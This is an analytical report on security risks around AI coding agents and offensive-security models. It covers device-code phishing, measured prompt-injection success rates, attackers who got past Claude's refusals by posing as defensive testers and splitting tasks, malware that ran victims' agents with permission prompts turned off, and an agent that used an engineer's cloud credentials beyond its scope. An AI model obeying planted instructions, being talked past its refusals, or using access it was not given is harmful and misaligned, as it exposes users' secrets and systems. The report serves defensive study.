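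Providers vet customers mainly to stop malicious account holders. They can reject someone with a false identity, and vetting may deter others because the provider knows whom to report. Vetting works less well against a genuine tester who goes beyond their contracts, but an employer can limit the damage by restricting what each employee can access and requiring a colleague to approve every release.

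In the remaining cases, the person the provider checked has done nothing dishonest, so a more thorough background check would make almost no difference. Protection would come instead from securing approved customers' accounts and machines, which the provider can require them to do.

### Stolen accounts and device-code phishing

A program in a terminal cannot easily display a login page, so many such programs show a short code and ask the user to type it into a web page, where the user signs in as usual. The program then receives a token that lets it act for the user. According to *Device Code Phishing and Your Codex CLI* (2026), the terminal versions of Codex, GitHub's tools and the cloud services of Microsoft and Amazon all offer this kind of login.

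In device-code phishing, an attacker requests a sign-in code and persuades someone else to enter it. The sign-in page cannot verify that the person entering the code is the person who requested it. Taiwo and Dubree (2026), in *The New Hotness in Phishing*, point out that the victim signs in on Microsoft's real website and approves a genuine security prompt. The usual advice to check the page's address therefore doesn't help, and neither does a second login step, because the victim completes it for the attacker.

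In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers showed in a laboratory that this technique also works against AI coding agents (Oren and Edry, 2026, *The risks of device code authentication for AI coding agents*). They used GitHub Copilot CLI, which runs in a terminal, as their example. They stress that the technique applies to any program that uses this kind of login, so switching to another agent that logs in the same way would not remove the risk. A laboratory study cannot establish how many developers would fall for the attack.

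An attacker who obtains a token gains the rights attached to it. In *Introducing GitHub Device Code Phishing*, Praetorian, a company that carries out authorised attacks, says it typically requests access to the user's account details, repositories and workflows, which are the automated jobs in GitHub's build pipeline. A token with these rights could let an attacker read private code and change how the victim's company builds its software. Some tokens grant more access than their purpose requires. *GitHub token theft vulnerability exposed in VSCode browser editor* describes a token issued for editing code in a browser that works on everything the user can access, not just one repository.

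Attackers already use device-code phishing widely against ordinary office accounts. By early March 2026, Push Security had seen a fifteenfold increase. Microsoft described a large campaign that automatically created fresh codes on demand, getting around the 15-minute limit on each code. In November the security firm Huntress traced 468 fake devices to a single operation, which had attached them to 326 Microsoft 365 identities at 305 organisations. ThreatRoundup's *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants* (2026) warns that resetting the victim's password does not remove the attacker's access in these cases, but deleting the fake device does.

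Companies can reduce this risk by turning off device-code login for staff who don't need it and by issuing tokens that expire quickly and grant limited access. After a theft, they have to change the password, revoke the tokens and remove any devices the attacker added.

A stolen account poses a greater risk if its owner has access to an offensive-security model. The owner has already been approved, so an intruder could probably turn on the permissive behaviour in the model menu.

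### Hijacked agents

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent follows an outsider's instructions. It works because everything the agent reads goes into the same prompt as the user's request, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which parts come from the user. If a file contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may act on it.

*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* describes AIShellJack, a test framework that gives an assistant a poisoned file of coding rules and a normal programming task, then records which commands the assistant runs. Across 314 malicious instructions, the attack success rate ranged from 41% to 84%. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) reports success rates of 66.9% to 84.1% across five programming scenarios for 314 such instructions in Cursor, a popular AI code editor. The two publications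 overlap, so they do not independently confirm each other. The test also favours the attacker, because an assistant is supposed to obey its file of coding rules.

*Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested newer tools in August 2026, with the attack hidden in a project's configuration or test files. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded, followed by the share in which the agent raised an alert:

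| Agent and model | Setting up the project | Running the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 31.0% / 33.3% | 51.3% / 10.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 25.0% / 32.5% | 45.0% / 2.5% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 17.1% / 20.0% | 11.8% / 2.9% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% / 38.9% | 12.5% / 7.5% |

With GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded more than four times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, another coding agent, so the software around the model evidently matters a great deal. Switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 within Codex made a much smaller difference, which could be chance because the percentages appear to come from only about 40 runs each. On another task, attacks succeeded in 2.6% to 17.5% of runs, with almost no alerts.

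The same experiment varied how the user phrased the request. With GPT-5.4 in Codex, a vague request full of typing errors raised the success rate for setting up the project from 31.0% to 37.5%, and a terse one lowered it to 17.5%. These differences, too, could be due to chance. The low alert rates for running tests are more worrying. They may be low because running tests normally involves executing the project's own code.

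In a demonstration by the security firm Adversa AI, one successful attack exposed a file of production passwords. The firm's researchers asked Copilot CLI to read a web page that contained hidden instructions, while the agent was in a mode that carries out steps without asking for approval. Heaton reports that the file's contents reached the researchers' server 28 seconds later, and nothing on the screen showed that they had left. One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, and two others refused. With automatic model selection, the user does not see which model is handling the session. GitHub declined to treat the finding as a vulnerability.

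Outsiders can plant instructions in many places. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports on a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems, in which a harmless-looking repository exposed Claude Code users to remote control of their machines. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how hidden text in Microsoft's service for managing software projects can lead an agent to sensitive data through the developer's permissions. *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) covers a class of flaws in the built-in browsers of five tools, including Codex, that let a malicious page steal credentials, read local files and even get an agent to disable its own safeguards. These demonstrations provide no attack rates, but they make it hard to list what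 an agent can safely read.

Software projects download packages of code written by other people, and some packages run code as soon as an agent or developer installs them. A malicious package can therefore do harm without manipulating the model, so better training against prompt injection would not help, but a sandbox could contain the damage.

Vetting users cannot prevent a hijack, because the vetted user is the victim. Approved security staff may be more exposed than other developers because their work includes reading malware, suspicious repositories and attackers' websites, where planted instructions are most likely to be.

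### Agents that exceed their scope

An agent can also do harm without being asked to. Smith (2026), in *Developer Weekly Briefing*, retells a case from HYPR, a company that sells identity checks. A coding agent in a real deployment found an engineer's Amazon cloud credentials and used them. The company had assumed the agent would not do this, but had no technical barrier to prevent it.

The proposed control makes sense, although HYPR sells a product for this problem and one anecdote doesn't show how common the problem is. Each agent gets its own identity, linked to a named human supervisor, and can use one tool at a time, with a token that expires after a single task. Bojan Simic, HYPR's chief executive, says that telling an agent again not to do something "is still non-deterministic", meaning that a model that has followed an instruction many times may still break it the next time.

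The problem is harder in security testing because human testers often use passwords they find to get further into a network, and a client may want to know how far an intruder could go. An agent that finds the payroll server's password while testing the invoice website therefore needs a rule enforced outside the model, or a person it must ask before using the password.

### A developer with 40 repositories

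To illustrate the effect of narrowing permissions with invented numbers, suppose a developer at the invoicing company has a coding agent that can read all 40 of the company's repositories, although the developer works almost entirely in two. The agent can also use one cloud key, which opens both the test and live databases, and one deployment token, which publishes new versions to a thousand customers. The build pipeline uses the same token.

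The company then limits both the developer and the agent to those two repositories. It replaces the cloud key with one that expires after an hour and gives access only to the test database, which contains made-up patients. It leaves the deployment token only in the pipeline, where a second employee must approve every release and every change to the pipeline.

| Route | Reach before | Reach after |
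|---|---|---|
| Malicious developer | 40 repositories, live patient records and releases to every customer | Two repositories and made-up records; a release needs a colleague's approval |
| Stolen GitHub account | 40 repositories, and perhaps every customer through a change to the pipeline | Two repositories; a change to the pipeline needs approval |
| Hijacked agent | Everything the developer could reach, including the key and the token | Two repositories and a short-lived key to made-up records |
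| Agent exceeding its scope | The live database, if the agent tries the cloud key there | The test database |

Most of the benefit comes from the changes to the key and the token, which gave access to real patients' records and to every customer's software. Cutting the repositories from 40 to two helps less, because the remaining two contain the company's main product. A thief who copied them could still find the missing invoice check and use it against the clinics. If the company had time for only one of these changes, it should probably deal with the deployment token.

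The company also has to narrow the developer's own access. If it restricted only the agent, a malicious developer could open the other 38 repositories in a browser. Someone with a stolen GitHub token could open them too, because the token grants the account's permissions whatever the agent's settings.

Even with these precautions, a hijacked agent could add a subtle flaw to the invoicing code, and a colleague could approve it in a long list of harmless changes. The precautions also slow daily work. When a bug involves a third repository, the developer has to request access and wait. People who tire of such interruptions tend to grant broad, permanent permission, which is how the passwords in Apiiro's count ended up in a settings file.

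### What a more permissive model adds

None of this harm strictly requires an offensive-security model. In *A Practical Guide to Security in November 2026*, Cable (2026) argues that an attacker with a stolen credential or an unpatched server to target does not need sophisticated AI, and that long-established precautions still work. Cable was writing for Cognition, which makes a coding agent and has an interest in reassuring customers, but the British government's cyber security agency has reached a similar view. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the agency's account of recent attacks by AI agents. According to that account, the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and used tools that a typical attacker could already get. Attackers had become faster and more persistent at low cost, with the help of cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

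The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* contrasts the industry's worry about dangerous models with flaws in ordinary coding agents that put businesses at risk now. The measurements support this, since *Beyond the Payload* recorded its hijacks with general models and anyone could use the passwords on GitHub without a model. A company would usually protect itself better by removing an unnecessary deployment token than by forbidding its staff to use GPT-6 Cyber.

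How much a more permissive model adds to the risk depends on what the attacker already has. An attacker with the cloud key to the live database gains little, but one with only the two repositories gains much more, because the model can look for flaws in the code and build working exploits for them. OpenAI's general models refuse nearly all such requests, but the added risk should be measured against the best open-weight model, which a criminal can use without a stolen account.

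Hijacks may also be more likely to succeed against permissive models. In Adversa's test, two models protected the password file by refusing. GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write a program that extracts saved logins from Chrome, so it might be less likely to refuse a similar request that arrives through a web page. But refusing a user's request and ignoring planted text are different skills, and a developer could weaken one without weakening the other. Running the same injections against GPT-6 Cyber and Astra would test this directly.

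Narrowed permissions are less dependable with a skilled model because they work only if the agent cannot break through the barrier that enforces them. In OpenAI's test, Astra broke nearly half of the sandbox components. Astra is a general model, so skill matters more here than permissiveness. But a model trained to accept offensive-security work may agree to attack a barrier when a general model would often refuse.

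Mistakes about the target also become more dangerous. If a developer asks for a penetration test and accidentally types the address of the clinics' live servers, a general model would probably refuse, but a Daybreak Red model may go ahead. The model could not reach those servers if the developer had followed OpenAI's advice to keep such work away from production systems.

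## Documented misuse of coding agents

The first well-documented attacks with coding agents date from the summer and autumn of 2025, months before OpenAI released its first offensive-security model. Attackers ran the agent themselves in some cases and tried to use one the victim had already installed in others.

### Extortion and espionage with Claude Code

Anthropic (2025) reported in August that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from organisations in several countries and extort money from them. The agent ran commands inside the victims' networks instead of only giving advice. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) quotes the company's account of the last stage, in which Claude analysed stolen financial records to set the ransoms and wrote the notes that appeared on victims' screens.

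Despite Anthropic's existing safeguards, the criminal attacked at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. According to the security news site OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that such work might once have required a team of skilled people. The security company Tenable (2025) reports that Anthropic closed the criminal's accounts and built a classifier and a new detection method for similar activity.

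In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets and a handful of confirmed break-ins, so most of the attempts may have failed.

The operators got past Claude's refusals by pretending to have permission. They told it that it was doing defensive tests for a cybersecurity firm, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. MITRE, which maintains the standard catalogue of attack techniques, reports that they also split each attack into small tasks. A model given one task at a time is unlikely to recognise the whole operation.

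*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how the group ran Claude Code on a machine with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools, and connected it to open-source penetration-testing programs. Claude ran the tools and decided what to try next. The group used 30 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue, but dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk each used about as many. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude to link the steps into one operation.

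Claude carried out 80 to 90% of this operation independently, according to Paul, Weiss's summary. This figure can mislead because an agent can do nearly all the work by count even when a person makes the most important decision. For example, a person might pick a ministry to attack, and an agent might then run 500 commands. Only Anthropic has the logs needed to check the figure.

### Attacks through the victims' own tools

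Nx, a tool for building software, is downloaded 4.6 million times a week. According to the security company Snyk, attackers changed an automated job in the Nx repository on 24 August 2025 so that the job sent them the token for publishing new versions. Two days later they used the token to publish versions of Nx that contained malware.

The malware ran as soon as a developer installed the package. It looked for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and checked whether the machine had the command-line version of an AI coding agent (Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q). If it found one, it ran the agent with permission requests turned off and a prompt asking for a list of sensitive files. CyberInsider reports that the malware then uploaded the stolen data to new public repositories in the victim's own GitHub account, where anyone could read it.

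Kurmi (2025) found that the malicious versions stayed available for just over five hours. GitHub began disabling the repositories about ten and a half hours after the first malicious release. By then the attackers had stolen thousands of developers' credentials, according to Okta's *The s1ngularity attack*.

It is unclear how much the agents contributed to this total. The malware also searched for secrets by ordinary means, and JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) says only that it "attempted" to use the agents. AI may also have played a part at the start of the incident, as the AI Incident Database includes an estimate that Claude Code generated a code contribution before the publishing token was stolen.

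In July 2025, a month before the Nx attack, an outsider inserted a destructive prompt into the official Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code. It instructed the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the prompt in a public release, but said that a syntax error had kept it from running and that no customer had suffered damage.

The evidence for the Nx attack is stronger than for Anthropic's two cases because the malware was public and Snyk, JFrog and others could each analyze it. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025), one such analysis, appeared the day after the attack. Outsiders cannot examine the conversations between Claude and the Chinese group in the same way.

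### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used the company's general-purpose Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

| Attacker | Targets and results | Work done by the AI | Work done by people |
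|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Set up phishing sites, ran commands on victims' systems, rebuilt malware | Chose the targets and refined the workflows |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | An airline, an energy company and several software suppliers, among others | Tested stolen credentials, explored networks, exported data | Set general goals and made the ransom demands |
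| Chinese-speaking group in Hunan | About 50 organisations; data stolen from a company and a government agency | Searched for zero-days, wrote and tested exploits, scouted networks | Built the tools and joined in some intrusions |
| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | 42 political and media targets, with access to at least 14 | Helped write an exploit, ran subagents, built a search engine for stolen data | Directed the campaign and published the data |
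| Russian-speaking thief of AI keys | About 30 AI companies in four days | Searched for flaws and exploited them in parallel | Set the scope for each target |

The Russian group used AI agents to keep its malware hidden. The agents monitored whether security products detected the malware, and when one did, they changed and rebuilt it until the detection stopped. Security companies rely on new detections to slow attackers down, but the group's automation removed much of that delay. The group also stole email from at least eight organisations, gaining access mainly through device-code phishing.

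The attacks in the ShinyHunters cases were fast. One attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another broke into a software supplier and took the data of roughly 200 of its customers. That attacker then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of this work.

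One of these criminals also claimed to have earned bug bounties (rewards for reporting vulnerabilities) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, a record of paid reports is weak evidence that someone is an honest researcher.

The hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen API keys, which let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. The attacker's software switched between keys and mixed its requests with those of the real owners, so the traffic looked to Anthropic like it came from legitimate paying customers. ShinyHunters affiliates likewise stole a victim's AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. These are the clearest public examples of attackers misusing models through stolen accounts.

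Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and the trade publication CyberScoop led its coverage with much the same point. The cases only partly support this. Anthropic's attribution of the Russian operation is consistent with Midnight Blizzard, an established state-linked espionage group. Two members of the Hunan operation, which CyberScoop describes as run by undergraduates, were students, but one had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another. The hacktivist is the best example, since one person got into at least 14 organisations, though nobody knows how many they would have got into without AI.

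The Hunan group's work came closest to what offensive-security models are trained to do. Its agents reverse-engineered the software of network devices, guessed where flaws might be, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in a lab. They found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic reports that the group confirmed in its lab several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, which Anthropic does not name. The group used general models, even though those models are trained to refuse such requests.

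Most of the other attacks relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices. Anthropic also notes that people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, so more autonomous attacks are not necessarily more damaging.

### The 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 80% had misused Claude Code. Most accounts used the model before an attack, with 560 using it to develop malware and only 54 using it to move between machines inside a network.

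The 80% figure probably overstates how much attackers prefer coding agents. The researchers included only accounts whose activity they could describe in detail, and an agent that runs hundreds of commands leaves far more detail than a short chat.

Among users Anthropic had banned, those who used only the chat interface, only the API or only coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk scores. This comparison cannot show how much coding agents help attackers in general, because the sample includes only people who had done something bad enough for Anthropic to notice and ban them. A chat user who got a little harmless-looking advice would not be in the data.

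The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Their risk score adds up the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact, so an account can score well above zero without a known victim. The score measures how worrying the misuse looked to Anthropic, whose own model the attackers had misused.

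### Disputes over the providers' accounts

In October 2025, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that attackers were using new tactics or that its models had given them "novel offensive capabilities" (The Washington Times, 2025). OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes one case in which accounts apparently run by Russian-speaking criminals tried to use ChatGPT to develop malware, including programs that steal passwords. OpenAI linked the accounts to such criminals because the users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminal groups.

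Five weeks later Anthropic called the Chinese espionage campaign a "fundamental shift" in how advanced attackers use AI. The two companies may have faced different attackers. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mainly cover romance scams and covert influence campaigns, and none describes a break-in carried out with a coding agent. The companies may also disagree less than their language suggests, since Anthropic now says that the techniques are old and that AI has made them cheaper.

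Several security researchers criticised Anthropic's November 2025 report for leaving out indicators of compromise, the technical traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attacker's servers. Other companies can use these to search their own records for the same intruder, and researchers can use them to compare the case with known attacks. Because the report omitted them, readers had to trust Anthropic about who the attackers were and what they had done. MITRE's entry appears to rest on Anthropic's account, so it does not independently confirm those claims.

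The September 2026 report addresses much of this criticism. It lists the attackers' network addresses, domain names and malware names, and it connects the Russian group's attacks on hotel guests to a method that Microsoft had described separately in July. Outsiders can use these details to confirm that the attacks took place, but not what Claude did, because a command looks the same in the victim's records whether a person or a model wrote it.

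Complaints have continued. The National (2026) quotes a user of the social network X saying that the company publishes "more stuff that cannot be verified". One anonymous post is weak evidence of what experts think, but the complaint is fair when applied to Claude's share of the work.

Critics also point to Anthropic's commercial interests. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he also has a commercial interest in how the public sees Anthropic. A dramatic report can make a model look powerful and its maker look vigilant. It can also support advice that helps sales, such as Anthropic's recommendation to buy AI access only through authorised channels, although that advice is sound given the thefts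 Anthropic describes.

Anthropic also had an incentive not to publish these reports, because they show that criminals used its products for weeks before it stopped them. It could have left out the 17 extortion victims to protect its image. The details that make Anthropic look bad are therefore more credible than its general claims about a new era of attacks.

Each provider also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers combine AI with ordinary tools and may use different models at different stages. For example, Anthropic's logs could show Claude writing an exploit without showing that another model had found the flaw.

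### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The account of what happened comes mainly from Binance's own incident report, published five days later.

*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the attack began in June, when an engineer on the team responsible for the exchange's wallets tried to install an AI coding tool, clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.

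The attackers next approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes several rounds of interviews with a company that did not exist, followed by a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that approves transfers. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP, before moving on to other currencies.

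By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, some 45% of the total. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor for the theft (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies the accusation.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the AI tool was the only new element. Segal lists the other steps as a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad, and says, "None of it required a model." Cybore sells a system that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so it has an interest in the fake-interview part of the story, but playing down the role of attackers' AI does little to sell that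 product.

Segal is mostly right about the novelty. The Binance theft appears to be the first on this scale in which a victim's AI tool played a part, although the Nx malware had tried to turn victims' AI tools against them fourteen months earlier.

The newest step was not necessarily the most important. Neither Segal nor Constantin explains what the tool did on 20 October or what permissions it had. If it only saved the attackers time, removing it would have changed little, but if it could run commands on other engineers' machines, it may have been the only quick way to reach them. In either case, a narrower deployment permission might have prevented the theft. The June infection came from a false advertisement and could have caught someone looking for any other program, although Landymore's headline blames employees for "vibe coding", which means letting an AI write software from loose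 instructions.

Segal also points out that companies may learn about such attacks late because an engineer who reports a suspected fake job interview has to admit to having looked for another job, perhaps on a company laptop. Segal recommends promising in advance not to punish people who report this.

### Offensive-security models and trusted access

These accounts cover eleven attacks or attempted attacks that involved an AI model. Ten involved general models or ordinary tools built on them. The eleventh, the Binance theft, involved an internal tool whose underlying model is not publicly known. No public evidence connects an offensive-security model to any of them. The count excludes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents carried out during a test with no outsider directing them.

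There also appears to be no public case of anyone using a trusted-access account for an attack, whether an approved customer or someone who had stolen the account. This is only slightly reassuring. The 2025 attacks and OpenAI's February report all came before OpenAI's first offensive-security model. Anthropic's September report covers later months, but Anthropic can only see how people use Claude.

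Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which it attributes to the models' safeguards. Attackers may also have had little reason to try them if cheaper models already met their needs. Misuse by approved users would be even harder to detect, because the provider expects them to write exploits.

Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has 1,000 approved accounts and has found no abuse. If it would detect every abuser, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%, or three accounts. If it would detect only one abuser in ten, it can rule out only rates above about 3%, or 30 accounts, with the same confidence. Providers do not publish their detection rates, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

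The closest thing to a public case of misuse involves Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model. Members of a private online chat group gained access to it on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's web address from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks.

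The chat group was still using Mythos when Bloomberg published the story on 21 April. The public learned of the breach because the intruders talked to a journalist, which people planning a theft would have no reason to do. Contrast Security's chief information security officer, David Lindner, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and that a leak was bound to happen. He also said that China must already have got in, but offered no evidence beyond the chat group's success.

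Anthropic has seen criminal groups try to reach restricted models through AI suppliers, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. Some offer fake versions of Claude Code that steal every login on the developer's machine and keep sending new logins after the victim resets the old ones. The thief who attacked 30 AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to get a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. According to Anthropic, every attempt failed.

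## Whether giving defenders access first helps them

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their most capable security models partly to keep thieves out, and partly because they hope defenders who get a model early will fix flaws before attackers find them. This approach, called differential access, gives defenders a capability earlier, or in fuller form, than everyone else. It helps only if defenders can repair software before attackers catch up, and repairs to much open-source software have been slow.

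### Matching access to capability

Proponents of differential access set out the idea in detail in June 2025. They argued that AI developers were restricting security capabilities based on how attackers might misuse them, without asking which defenders needed them. Such restrictions cannot stop an intelligence service that builds its own models or steals someone else's. Ordinary companies would then face attacks they have no tools to prepare for, a situation the proponents call an offensive overhang.

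They describe three approaches, from open to closed:

| Approach | Suitable capabilities | Who gets them | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Modest ones, such as those of common open-weight models | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage Access | Medium- and higher-risk ones, such as building exploits | Vetted users, in tiers | Complex to run, and small organisations may lose out |
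| Deny by Default | Those that would give a small group the power of a state | A few defenders, or only the developer and governments | Most defenders go without |

To choose an approach, a developer rates the model's skill in several areas of security work from 0 (none) to 6 (equal to that of a well-resourced state). The highest score is the model's overall rating, so a model that scores 2 at staying hidden and 5 at finding flaws is rated 5. Safeguards can justify a wider release than the rating alone would. This reasoning fits OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, which the company rated Critical but made broadly available with safeguards. Anthropic's restricted first release of Claude Mythos Preview was closer to Deny by Default.

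The proponents also rank defenders by how much depends on them and how well they could use and protect a powerful model. They put "keystone defenders" such as Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the makers of Linux near the top, because one repair there protects millions of users. Power companies and water utilities are just as critical but may have nobody who could run such a model, so the proponents would often give access to the security firms and equipment makers that serve them instead. Independent researchers and universities come next. They can adopt new tools quickly, but they are numerous and hard to supervise, so they would be among the first to lose access if a model became much more dangerous.

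Finding more vulnerabilities would have done little to help some of the most critical organisations. The proponents reviewed five well-known attacks on infrastructure. In three, including the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack, the attackers exploited no major software vulnerability, and the other two depended mostly on badly configured systems.

The proponents suggest a filter that blocks dual-use requests, such as building a proof of concept, for most users. Independent researchers who pass an identity check could make these requests, but they would have to verify their identity each time they used the advanced features and accept closer logging. OpenAI launched a similar programme eight months later.

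Another suggestion is to let major software makers use a new model on their own products for 90 days before other people get it. Whether 90 days is enough depends on how long repairs take.

### Calculating the head start

A defender's useful head start on a particular flaw is a subtraction:

**Head start = time until attackers have a comparable model − (time to find the flaw + time to patch it + time to deploy the patch)**

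Suppose the supplier of the dental clinics' invoicing software gets a new model 180 days before attackers have anything comparable. Its own developers fix the flaw in the invoice page quickly. The model also finds a flaw in an open-source component that the software relies on, which two volunteers maintain in their spare time. All the numbers here are invented:

| Days | Supplier's own code | Volunteers' component |
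|---|---|---|
| Until attackers have a comparable model | 180 | 180 |
| To find the flaw | 10 | 10 |
| To write and release the patch | 20 | 150 |
| For users to install it | 30 | 60 |
| **Head start** | **120** | **−40** |

The supplier finishes with four months to spare. The users of the volunteers' component are still installing the patch on day 220, when attackers have had a comparable model for 40 days.

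Publication can make things worse for the volunteers. If the person who found their flaw reports it on day 10 and publishes the details 90 days later, attackers can read about it on day 100. The patch comes out on day 160 and the last users install it on day 220, so some users are exposed for 120 days after disclosure, three times the result of the subtraction.

The supplier's result is also too optimistic, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. Clinics that were slow to update would be at risk for up to 30 days, although that is still better than an attacker finding the flaw before a patch exists.

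### How fast maintainers repair flaws

The best public figures on fixing vulnerabilities come from two programmes. Anthropic uses its models, including Mythos Preview, to search open-source software for vulnerabilities and reports what it finds to the maintainers. Much of this work is part of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic also gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI's programme, Patch the Planet, focuses more on fixes. Engineers from the security company Trail of Bits check the models' findings and write patches with the maintainers.

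| Programme and date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic, 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Patch the Planet, early November | 2,055 | 472 | 23% |

The May figures come from Anthropic's dashboard, as Openwall (2026) recorded them. The later figures come from Anthropic (2026) and Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*.

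Anthropic's share doubled between May and November, but the number of unpatched reports roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those five months, Anthropic sent about 650 reports a month and maintainers patched about 100. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

The low share does not necessarily mean that maintainers ignore 88% of serious flaws, because many reports are recent and some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some of those may be false alarms that need no patch. Maintainers also seem to deal with the worst problems first. In May they had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported, or 14%, compared with 6% of all its reports.

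The counts are uncertain. Anthropic lowered some of its totals in November after finding that many reports were duplicates (*About this dashboard*, 2026). VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found several cases in which the patch appears to be older than Anthropic's report. In those cases, a maintainer may have found the flaw independently, or another researcher may have reported it first.

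The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calculated in May that maintainers had patched less than 1% of the flaws Glasswing had found. That figure is probably too low, because the total of more than 10,000 flaws appears to include some in partners' own products, which the partners can fix without telling anyone, while the patches counted were all in open-source projects.

Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws remain unreported to maintainers because it and its partners lack the capacity. Its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%, but had sent only 1,862 to maintainers. Some of the remaining confirmed flaws were duplicates or already known. A thief who copied the list would have many targets that nobody was fixing.

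Patch the Planet's figures suggest that writing patches takes more capacity than accepting them. Trail of Bits and the maintainers had patches for 679 of the 2,055 reports, and projects had accepted 472 of these, about 70%. The other 1,376 had no patch, though some may never need one, because the total includes reports that Trail of Bits or the maintainers closed after a first look. Trail of Bits noted at the start, in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), that several projects take reports through private channels, so the public count may also miss repairs.

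A single project can have a lot of fixes to review. Trail of Bits' list has more than a hundred entries for Scapy, a tool for inspecting network traffic. Many involve malformed data that stops Scapy from recording. Each entry links to a proposed fix, but someone who knows Scapy still has to check that the fix doesn't break anything.

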